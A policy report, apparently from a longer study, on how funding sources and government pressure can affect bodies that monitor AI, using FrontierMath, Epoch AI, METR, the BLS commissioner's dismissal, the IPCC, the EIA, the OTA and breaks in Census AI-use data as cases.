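Most monitors combine several of these funding sources. The OECD, for instance, receives gifts as well as members' dues, and the UN panel has relied on three governments and a private fund. The sources also differ in how easily the payer can stop paying. A client can stop when its contract ends and a foundation when its grant does, but a company could escape a levy only by getting the law changed.

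Philanthropy is the usual choice for funding a new body. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, recommend it as the main source of money for an international body that would use public information to look for AI systems operating outside human control. They argue that foundations can plan beyond the next election and, unlike governments, have no national interest to protect. But they point out that foundations don't answer to voters and can lose interest faster than governments change. The foundations that pay for AI safety work are mostly American or British, and they hold particular views about which risks matter. A monitor that depended on them might track loss of control every month but never count the people a faulty program had wrongly denied welfare benefits.

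### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The best-documented funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI received the questions and answers, except for 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. A monitor of AI's social effects could easily sign a similar contract.

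The contract also prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. For about six weeks, readers of Epoch's paper could not have known who had paid. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI then advertised that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0 percent. Epoch now named OpenAI as its partner, but did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. That explanation came after a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, had complained about the secrecy.

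More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements and were told not even to email each other about the questions. According to the post, most thought that only Epoch would ever use the problems. Epoch later acknowledged that many had not known about the sponsor, and that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public didn't learn the sponsor's name, but Epoch was responsible for not informing its own contributors.

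There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch said the company had verbally agreed not to. But a company can benefit from having the answers in other ways, for example by testing several versions of a model and announcing the one that scores best. Epoch had described the 50 held-back problems as a safeguard while it was still preparing them. Even when complete, a set that small can detect only a large advantage. If a model solved 25 percent of the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI had, its score on 50 equally difficult problems would have to fall to about 12 percent before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

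In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent. This score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the model and the set of problems had both changed. Still, Epoch was evidently free to publish a much lower score for its sponsor's product. On the public record, OpenAI's funding delayed a disclosure and gave the company an advantage over rivals who could not see the problems, but nobody has shown that it changed a score Epoch published.

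Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information unprompted. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. These changes deal with the secrecy, but they would not stop another sponsor from owning the test the public uses to judge its products.

### What Epoch AI, METR and the AI Index disclose

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Since 2022, Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million, or 96 percent, of the $50.1 million listed with amounts. Almost half of Coefficient Giving's total came in a single grant in October 2026.

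Epoch also lists its clients, but not how much they pay. They include four companies whose models it compares (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic), as well as investment firms, the European Union's AI Office and the British technology ministry. OpenAI appears twice for 2026, once for an audit of FrontierMath's data.

Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data agreements, doesn't lobby, and aims to charge at least what consultants would, so that donations don't subsidise its clients. But it also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, arguing that any gains will help it when its work matters most. These holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, so the conflict is probably small. Still, a finding that data centre construction had stalled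 could reduce the value of Epoch's reserves, and Epoch could avoid the conflict by investing in other assets.

METR is stricter about company money and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, with a small contract from the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. As worded, the ban does not cover investors or former employees who still own shares.

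The companies give METR large amounts of free use of their models. If one of them stopped, METR would have to pay for that use or do less testing. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR also promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it could not remove.

METR discloses less than Epoch about how much its donors give. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but its funding page names donors without listing what each gave. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much METR depends on its largest donor, as they can for Epoch. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality rules cover funding information as well as AI companies' secrets.

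The Stanford AI Index names its data partners and the employers of its steering committee. Stanford also requires its faculty to report outside financial interests to the university every year, but these reports are not written for the Index's readers, and the rule does not cover a committee member who works for Google or Anthropic. The Index's data and collaborators may be a more important source of influence. Schmidt Sciences, which worked with the Index on its science chapter, also funds Epoch and METR, and the Index relies on Epoch's data. If one or two foundations lost interest in AI, several sources that appear separate could shrink at once.

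### Developers that pay their own verifiers

Some American states have begun to write rules for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI product meets a standard. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that developers currently choose and pay the bodies that check them. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks it to be.

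They compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market fell. AI has no single rating that investors all rely on, but a hospital or school choosing a chatbot might trust a certificate in much the same way.

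The problem would also affect a monitor that used verifiers' reports as data. For example, if the monitor counted the serious flaws that verifiers found each year, and developers gradually moved to the most lenient verifiers, the count would fall even though the products were as dangerous as before.

METR avoids the problem by not charging. But few organisations can raise $71 million from donors, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers still pay but no longer choose who gets the money. An Illinois law requires large developers to be audited yearly from 2028 by outside auditors who are "financially independent" of them, but it does not name a body to approve the auditors.

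### Disclosure, pooled funds and recusal

The cheapest remedy is to publish who gave money, how much and on what conditions. The conditions matter most. When Epoch named OpenAI as a sponsor in December 2024, readers still did not know that OpenAI owned the problems. A monitor should publish any clauses that let a funder choose questions, see data early, comment on drafts or delay publication. It should also put a value on gifts in kind. Bollinger and colleagues single out computing power, because a monitor that runs on a developer's computers is badly placed to assess that developer.

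A pooled fund separates the payer from the researcher. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require companies to pay into a fund, with an administrator independent of them choosing the verifier. A company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the verifier for finishing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. It would also reserve money for repeating assessments, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund, but applicants could not vote on awards, which would limit their influence too.

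The Health Effects Institute in the United States is a helpful precedent for a social monitor because it studies harm to the public. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund it, and separate committees oversee the research and review the results. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two influential studies that linked air pollution to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them, even though car makers had helped pay for it and the finding was against their interests.

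Pooling works less well if the payments are voluntary. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. But the Board needs more money from time to time, and only Meta provides it.

Recusal means a person with an interest in the outcome takes no part in the work. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or a close relative own shares. They also want verifiers barred from selling advice to the companies they check, as American law bars financial auditors from selling many services to their clients. Recusal is harder in a small team, such as the seven people who produce the AI Index. It also doesn't work when a donor pays everyone's salary, because the whole staff would have to step aside.

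### A cap on any one funder's share

Bollinger and colleagues propose an enforceable cap on the share of funding that comes from any single funder or any one region, but they don't suggest a percentage. They would count a company's money as company money even if it arrived through a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities.

If one donor gave $6 million of a monitor's $10 million budget, a 25 percent cap would limit that donor to $2.5 million, and the monitor would have to find $3.5 million elsewhere. If it found none, its budget would fall by more than $3.5 million, because the cap is a share of the total and would shrink with it. With $4 million from its other donors, the monitor could accept only about $1.33 million from this one, for a total budget of about $5.33 million.

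Under the same cap, Epoch could have accepted only about $0.7 million from Coefficient Giving instead of $47.8 million, because its other listed donors have given about $2.2 million since 2022. Epoch would have been more independent of its main donor but would have had barely enough money to exist. A better rule for a young organisation might start with a high cap and lower it over five years, with the largest donor promising in advance not to withdraw suddenly. The cap would also have to treat funds under common control as one funder, or a donor could get around it by splitting a gift between two foundations.

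### A levy on developers

A levy on developers could provide the same money without donors. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.01 percent levy would raise $10 million. That is one cent per $100 of sales, so it would be hard to argue that the levy slowed innovation.

A company with $40 billion of the revenue would pay 40 percent of the budget, well above a 25 percent cap. Such a large share matters less than it would for a gift, because the company couldn't reduce its payment after a critical report. Defining AI revenue is a harder problem. A company that sells only chatbot subscriptions is easy to charge, but Google also uses AI to improve its search engine and advertising, and it would have a strong incentive to classify that income as something else. Legislators could instead set the monitor's budget first and divide the cost among companies by their number of users, including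 users of free products.

The US Office of Financial Research works this way. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to collect data and study threats to the financial system. The Federal Reserve funded it at first, but since 2012 the office has charged the largest financial firms, mainly banks, in proportion to their assets. A bank that dislikes a report still has to pay, and the office doesn't have to ask Congress for a budget every year.

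But the levy doesn't protect the office from the government. The office is part of the Treasury, whose secretary sets the charges, and the president appoints its director. In 2018 the Treasury laid off about 40 of the office's staff as part of a much larger reduction, even though the banks could easily have paid for them. The cuts also lowered the banks' bills, so the banks had little reason to defend the office.

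A levy does not stop lobbying either. In 2013 the office published a study of whether asset managers could endanger the financial system. The industry attacked the study's data and reasoning, and some of the criticism was fair. Regulators later shifted their attention from individual firms to the industry's activities. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold above which banks must pay the levy from $50 billion to $250 billion. AI developers could likewise ask for a higher threshold or a narrower definition of a chatbot, and a monitor might then have less to measure even if its income were secure.

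### Evidence that funding changed a finding

A donor's approval of a result is weak evidence that the donor influenced it, because foundations often fund researchers who already agree with them. Comparing a group's work before and after it gained a donor would be more informative, but Epoch has had the same main donor since 2022, so there is little earlier work to compare.

Medical researchers have compared large numbers of drug trials and found that those sponsored by manufacturers have favourable conclusions more often than other trials. A similar comparison for AI would need many studies of the same question, such as the share of users who depend emotionally on a chatbot. It would also have to account for companies choosing sympathetic researchers.

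A pooled fund could test whether the source of funding affects findings by assigning it at random. Suppose 20 teams analysed the same usage records, with half chosen by lot to work under contract to a developer and the other half to receive public money. If the developer-funded teams estimated the rate of dependence at 4 percent on average and the publicly funded teams estimated it at 7 percent, and the gap was too large to be chance, the funding would be the likely cause. The experiment would be expensive, but a monitor could run it once for an important indicator.

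Drafts and dates are easier to collect. An outside auditor could compare the draft a funder received with the published version, and note every figure that was cut or moved to an appendix. The auditor could also measure how long favourable and unfavourable results took to be published. If unfavourable results regularly took three months longer, and the delay began when the funder received the draft, the monitor would need to explain why.

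Studies that never began would leave no drafts. A monitor would have to keep a list of the projects it had proposed to funders and publish it after a year or two to reveal them. If funders supported every proposal on productivity and rejected every proposal on dependence on AI, readers would at least know which questions no funder had been willing to pay for.

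## How governments can influence findings

A government can influence a public monitor in most of the ways a donor can influence a private one, and it can also replace the person in charge. Suppose a national office plans to report, three weeks before an election, that signs of emotional dependence on chatbots have doubled among teenagers. A minister who fears bad publicity could dismiss the director, insist on approving the text, or delay the release until after the election. If she had known earlier, she could have changed the office's remit, as ministers have done with AI safety institutes, or cut its budget so that the survey never took place.

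Cancelling a survey can look like ordinary cost-cutting, so it attracts less attention than dismissing a statistician. Dismissals can still do lasting damage. In January 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards, official inflation was around 10 percent, while independent economists estimated about twice that. The government fined some of those economists for publishing their estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data.

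### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate of the jobs added in May and June from 291,000 to 33,000. According to AEI's *Revise the Messenger*, the cut was the Bureau's largest two-month downward revision outside a recession since 1968. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Senate had confirmed her the year before by 86 votes to 8.

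Trump wrote that the figures were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said instead that the aim of the firing was more transparent and reliable data, according to Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025). Senator Roger Marshall, who had voted to confirm McEntarfer, accused her of incompetence, and the White House argued that overly optimistic first estimates had let the Federal Reserve delay cutting interest rates (The Fiscal Times' *Trumps Firing BLS Chief Carries Big Risks Experts Warn* (2025)).

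The complaint about reliability has some basis, because a badly wrong first estimate can lead a central bank to make a mistake. But large revisions don't show that anyone was incompetent. The Bureau publishes its first estimate before many of the employers in its survey have replied, and revises it in each of the next two months as late answers arrive. The revision of 258,000 was less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the survey's total, but it erased almost nine-tenths of the reported gain because monthly changes are so small relative to the total.

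The accusation of rigging is much weaker. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) says the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates, and the Daily Herald reports that the commissioner sees them only when they are final, two days before release. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence. It also quotes a post in which Trump accused McEntarfer of inflating job growth to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election, citing overstatements of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs. The Bureau announced both corrections before the election, the second only four days before, when they could only have hurt Harris.

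### The effect on the figures and on trust

No one has found evidence of political interference in the figures since then. The Bureau later reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026. On 7 August 2026, a few hours before the Senate confirmed McEntarfer's successor, Brett Matsumoto, it published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded her dismissal (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The Senate vote was 51 to 47, but it covered dozens of other nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

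Two former commissioners, one appointed by George W. Bush and one by Barack Obama, also considered the data trustworthy in May 2026, according to Straight Arrow's *Trump claimed economic data is ‘rigged’*. One, Erica Groshen, said that a group of experienced users was watching the figures and keeping in touch with Bureau staff. Such a group would probably notice a strange number, but it might not notice that a nervous commissioner had decided against a new survey that could embarrass the president.

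The Bureau has suffered more visibly from a lack of money and staff. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that it had stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown also kept it from collecting the data for October 2025's unemployment rate, leaving the first gap in that series.

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy. They used an index based on how often American newspapers discuss uncertainty about economic policy. It averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week that began with it, a rise of 50 percent. They first subtracted the rise they would expect from the job revisions alone, based on past releases. Of the 253 news articles they counted that mentioned uncertainty, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau, so they attributed the same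 share of the remaining rise to the dismissal. This gave an increase of 9 percent, which they converted into about $20 billion of lost output.

That figure is a rough guess. An article that mentions the Bureau may be about weak hiring rather than the dismissal, and Trump had announced new tariffs on 31 July. Groshen also co-wrote the paper, and McEntarfer commented on a draft. Because the index measures newspaper coverage, it shows that the dismissal was big news during an anxious week but not whether people trusted the figures.

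Survey evidence on whether the dismissal reduced trust is mixed. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) reports that 40 percent of Americans agreed in June 2025 that federal statistics were generally accurate, compared with 39 percent in late August, three weeks after the dismissal, and 32 percent in late September. If the dismissal caused the fall, it took more than three weeks to have an effect. The share who thought the statistics were often biased was 29 percent in both June and September.

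A year later, AP-NORC (2026) found that 44 percent of adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Since 2024 the share had risen from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fallen from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats. The question covered all federal agencies, and many people seem to have answered according to which party held the White House. Half the public could likewise doubt an AI monitor's figures after every change of government, even if nobody had altered them.

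### Why governments may need a role

Excluding governments entirely also has disadvantages. Oweke argues that a scientific body with no connection to governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. A labour ministry that helped choose an indicator will find it harder to call the result irrelevant, and it may also pay for the survey. An elected government also needs some way to replace an agency head who does the job badly, as the problems at Britain's Office for National Statistics suggest.

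The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the best-known example of giving governments a role. Its 195 member governments first approve a chapter-by-chapter outline of each report, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse* (2026). Hundreds of volunteer scientists then write the chapters from published research, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve a summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without rewriting them, and the authors can reject a change to the summary that contradicts the chapters.

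According to dpa's *Klimawandel* (2026), once governments adopt the summary, they all recognise its findings as facts. An oil-exporting country can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegate approved. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that the panel's findings helped persuade countries to include the 1.5-degree warming limit in the Paris Agreement, and that international courts have cited them. No report on AI has comparable standing.

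Governments can still remove a great deal. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped write the report, complained that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation because they couldn't agree on it. The full chapter remained, but few ministers read the chapters. If governments approved a summary on AI and work in the same way, a finding that AI was reducing entry-level hiring might appear only deep in the full report.

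### The climate panel's dispute over dates and money

Governments are currently disputing when the IPCC will publish its next set of reports. In January 2024 they agreed that the final synthesis would appear in late 2029, but put off a detailed timetable for the three main reports that precede it (Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*). A long meeting in China in early 2025, which American envoys skipped, also ended without a deadline (Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*). In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and again failed to agree on a timetable, and this time they also left the 2027 budget unsettled.

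Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028, when governments will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that date, according to Down To Earth (2026). dpa describes all but Kenya as fossil fuel producers that have been trying to delay the reports. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". Scientists in poorer countries often struggle to take time off from their regular jobs for unpaid IPCC work. This problem is real, but a government that wants a delay for other reasons can also use it as a justification.

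Early on 4 December, after three days of online talks, the governments agreed on a budget of about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027. A French diplomatic source said that opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, and gave way after China joined the majority (La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*). France supports the 2028 date, so this is one side's account. The agreement lets work on all the planned reports continue, but governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. They also postponed funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports, according to a Climate Home News article relayed by UA.News.

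Governments could influence the reports in this dispute without changing any findings, because they controlled the schedule and the funding. The IPCC can survive a dispute of nearly three years because each of its assessments takes so long to produce. An annual report on AI delayed for that long would miss two or three editions, and developers would by then have replaced the models those editions would have covered.

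The UN's AI panel avoids part of this danger because governments neither approve its text nor vote on each publication date. But unlike the IPCC, it can't claim that every government has accepted its conclusions. A yearly monitor could get some of that support by asking governments to approve its subjects and definitions every few years, while its own staff remained responsible for the results. Governments that disliked a finding could publish signed objections beside it. The founding law should set the publication date and continue the previous year's budget if governments can't agree on a new one.

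### The Energy Information Administration

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has unusually clear legal protection for what it publishes. Congress created it in 1977, after an oil crisis in which many people distrusted both the oil companies' figures and the government's. The EIA is part of the Department of Energy, and the president appoints its administrator with the Senate's consent. But under section 205(d) of the department's founding act, the administrator can collect and analyse data without the department's approval, and doesn't have to "obtain the approval of any other officer or employee of the United States" for the substance of a statistical or forecasting report before publishing it.

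The rule has held up well when the EIA's results were inconvenient for the president. In 1998 President Clinton's economic advisers estimated that meeting the Kyoto climate treaty would require a carbon price of $14 to $23 a ton, while the EIA published estimates from $67 to $348. The estimates rested on different assumptions, especially about how far countries could trade emission permits, but the EIA's higher figures didn't help Clinton persuade the Senate. In April 2025, a week after President Trump signed orders meant to revive coal, the EIA published a forecast in which coal power declined steeply under the rules then in force.

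Section 205(d) lets the EIA's administrator publish reports without anyone's approval, but it does not protect the agency's staff or money. In 2011 Congress cut the EIA's budget by 14 percent, and the agency stopped work on the next edition of its international energy outlook. In the spring of 2025 it lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees during the administration's staff cuts. Too few people remained to write that year's international outlook, which ProPublica reported the agency had cancelled.

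The law also gives the administrator no fixed term, so the president can replace one who publishes unwelcome forecasts. It protects the administrator from interference by the energy secretary, but it doesn't protect the staff from a partisan administrator. An AI monitor would be better protected if senior career statisticians approved its methods and it published their reasons for every change. Matsumoto has promised a similar practice at the BLS, but a later commissioner could drop it.

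Without a clear national law, officials may disagree about who must approve a figure before it is released. Andreas Georgiou, the head of Greece's statistical office, reported a government deficit for 2009 that European statisticians accepted. European standards made the chief statistician solely responsible for approving such figures. But in 2017 a Greek court gave him a suspended prison sentence for sending them out without his board's approval.

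### Which protections have held

| Protection | Example | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | BLS commissioner, four years "unless sooner removed" | The president dismissed McEntarfer in her second year |
| Removal only for cause | Governors of the US Federal Reserve | Courts let Lisa Cook keep working while she challenged her removal |
| Notice and reasons before dismissal | Director of the US Census Bureau, 60 days | Untested for this post |
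| Publication without approval | EIA | Unwelcome reports appeared, but staff losses stopped others |
| Release dates set in advance | BLS jobs report | Bad news continued to appear, but a shutdown left a gap |
| No early access for ministers | UK Office for National Statistics, since 2017 | The rule has held, though no minister has openly challenged it |

McEntarfer's fixed term didn't protect her, because the law allowed the president to end it early. Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve had better protection because she could be removed only for cause. Trump announced in August 2025 that he was removing her over mortgage documents she had signed before joining the Federal Reserve, but she was able to stay in her post while she sued. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress can't give this protection to the single director of a powerful financial regulator. A chief statistician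 who only measures things would have a better argument for it, but no court has settled the question.

Fixed release dates have a good record of protecting statistics from interference, though they don't help if nobody has collected the data. In August 2026, for example, the BLS published revisions that were unwelcome.

Limits on early access to figures complement fixed release dates. Before 2017, British ministers and many officials saw some sensitive figures up to 24 hours before release, which gave them time to prepare an excuse or leak the numbers. The economist Alexander Kurov and two colleagues found that shortly before British releases, markets tended to move in the direction the figures would justify, and that this stopped after the statistical office ended early access. An AI monitor should apply the same rule to developers, because a figure about chatbot use could move their share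 prices.

The requirement to give notice before a dismissal may be weaker than it looks. If the Census Bureau's rule had applied to the BLS, McEntarfer would still have been in charge when the next jobs report came out in September. But federal inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, had a similar protection. The president had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

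## What keeps a monitor and its data series going

Protecting a monitor's director from dismissal does not guarantee that anyone will be collecting the same figures ten years later, because a data series can end while its institution continues. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau reworded its question about AI, which ended a series that had run for two years, even though the Bureau kept its staff, its sample and its two-week schedule. A series can also outlast the institution that started it. In 1940 the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, started a monthly survey to count unemployed Americans. The Census Bureau took over the survey before the government closed the agency in 1943, and the survey still produces the US unemployment rate.

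### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology, including its social and economic effects. The office wrote assessments and kept no indicators, but it is still one of the closest American precedents for a public monitor of AI. In 1995 Republican leaders, who had just won control of both chambers, proposed closing it to cut spending and congressional staff. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Republican policy committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, disagreed. According to OTA's final report, members of both parties tried to restore its funding in the House and the Senate. They failed, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

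Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* points out, so the office still exists in law. But Congress had to approve its funding each year, and the last appropriation paid for closing it down. Opponents could therefore shut the office through a spending bill, without winning a debate about whether Congress needed advice on technology.

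The office's small budget, $22 million in 1995, didn't protect it either. Harvard's Ash Center, in *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), calls the saving from closing it largely symbolic. A small office also has few employees and suppliers to defend it.

Reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) survived because other organisations kept copies. The Federation of American Scientists' *OTA Archive* has them online by year, and a university web archive preserves *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account of its work. But nobody was responsible for updating the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began pilot assessments in 2002 and had produced only 16 by 2019, according to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress then had the GAO create a larger science and technology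 office. A review by the National Academy of Public Administration did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had spent years building up its replacement.

A seven-year gap would damage a data series more than it damaged OTA's work, because researchers can still assess the technology of 1998, but it is too late to survey employers as they were then.

### The gap left by the 2025 shutdown

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could not run its household survey for October 2025 because of the government shutdown, and it published no unemployment rate for that month. It announced that it would publish employers' payroll figures for October with November's.

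Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed that summer, explained in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that firms can supply October's payroll data later, but the household survey can't be done afterward. A firm can look up how many people it paid, but a person would have to remember in December whether she had looked for work during one particular week in October.

The Bureau marks the missing values with a dash or a footnote instead of an estimate, which is sensible because readers could mistake an estimate for a measurement. The shutdown also forced the Bureau to weight November's answers differently, which made the standard error of the unemployment rate about 6 percent larger than usual, according to its technical notes.

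One missing month does little harm to a study of young people's employment over several years. The shutdown did more harm to the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) shows that the Bureau missed three rounds of data collection, between 6 October and 16 November, and will never make them up. When the survey resumed on 17 November, it used the broader AI question.

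The last results from the old question were due on 9 October but came out on 20 November. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used that release to argue that adoption had stalled. It estimated that the share of AI users, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent. The fall may have been real or a chance variation between panels. Further rounds with the same question would probably have shown which, but there were none.

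### Linking the old question to the new one

By late 2025, about 10 percent of American firms said they used AI "in producing goods or services". The average was about 18 percent over the first six rounds with the broader wording, "any of its business functions", as calculated from Kent Applied's table. Each panel of businesses answers once in six rounds. By July 2026, the share was about 22 percent.

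Growth accounts for very little of the jump from 10 to 18 percent. The old series had risen by about a quarter of a point a month since September 2023, so growth at that pace would explain less than one point of it.

An economist who wants a continuous series has to estimate how firms would have answered the old question in July. She could use proportional linking, which assumes that the two measures grow at the same rate. Since 10 is 56 percent of 18, she would take 56 percent of 22 and get about 12 percent. She could instead assume that the gap between the measures stays at 8 points, which gives 14 percent. The two methods imply different things about the firms that started using AI after the change.

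| Assumption about the 4 points of new users | July 2026 share on the old question |
|---|---|
| None used AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Just over half did (proportional linking) | about 12% |
| All did (subtracting the gap) | 14% |

The share of firms using AI in production has therefore grown by about a fifth or two-fifths since late 2025, depending on the method. The true figure could fall outside the range of 10 to 14 percent. Some companies that used AI only for advertising in November may have been using it in production by July, which would push the figure above 14 percent. Others may have stopped using it in production.

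The St. Louis Fed has shown that a ratio from one survey can mislead when applied to another. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. In the US, 10 percent of firms reported using AI in production, so the European relationship predicts that about 45 percent would report using it for any purpose. The new American survey question found 17 percent. The European survey lists specific technologies and the American one doesn't, so the ratio partly reflected how the surveys were written.

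One ratio may not suit all American firms either. According to Willison, the share of companies with at least 250 employees reporting AI use rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026. That is a ratio of 2.5, compared with 1.8 for all firms, though it includes a few months of growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees. If larger firms account for most of the growth, a ratio for all firms will give the wrong answer.

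Running both versions of the question for a time would have removed much of this uncertainty. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey in the twelve weeks after the change. If the Bureau had given a random half of them the old wording, it would have known the gap between the two versions' results to within roughly half a percentage point. That comparison alone would not show whether the gap or the ratio stayed constant over time. To track that, the Bureau could have kept asking a random tenth of the sample the old question. This would have produced nearly 12,000 answers every twelve weeks, enough to tell 12 percent from 14.

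The extra questions that the Bureau asked that winter are a partial substitute. They covered production of goods and provision of services separately, as the questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) shows. Researchers with access to individual answers could use them to estimate the narrower measure. But the questions covered the past six months, not two weeks, and the Bureau stopped asking them in February, so they can't show what happened by July.

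The change to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 broke the series again, also without an overlap, and a third break could follow. The president's order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of the term, according to Arnold & Porter. If Congress adopts a broader or narrower definition, the Bureau may have to change what it counts as well as the term it uses.

### Tests that become too easy

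A test of AI models can stop being useful even if its owner is well funded. METR estimates an agent's time horizon from its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so it needs some tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for that model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

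Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, and METR has almost no tasks longer than that. METR has to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. If the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 at 16 hours, halve each time the length doubles, the answer is 64 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 32 hours. With so few failures, the data may not show which is right. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

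Small decisions about the analysis also start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the curve. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of older models less, so progress looked somewhat slower.

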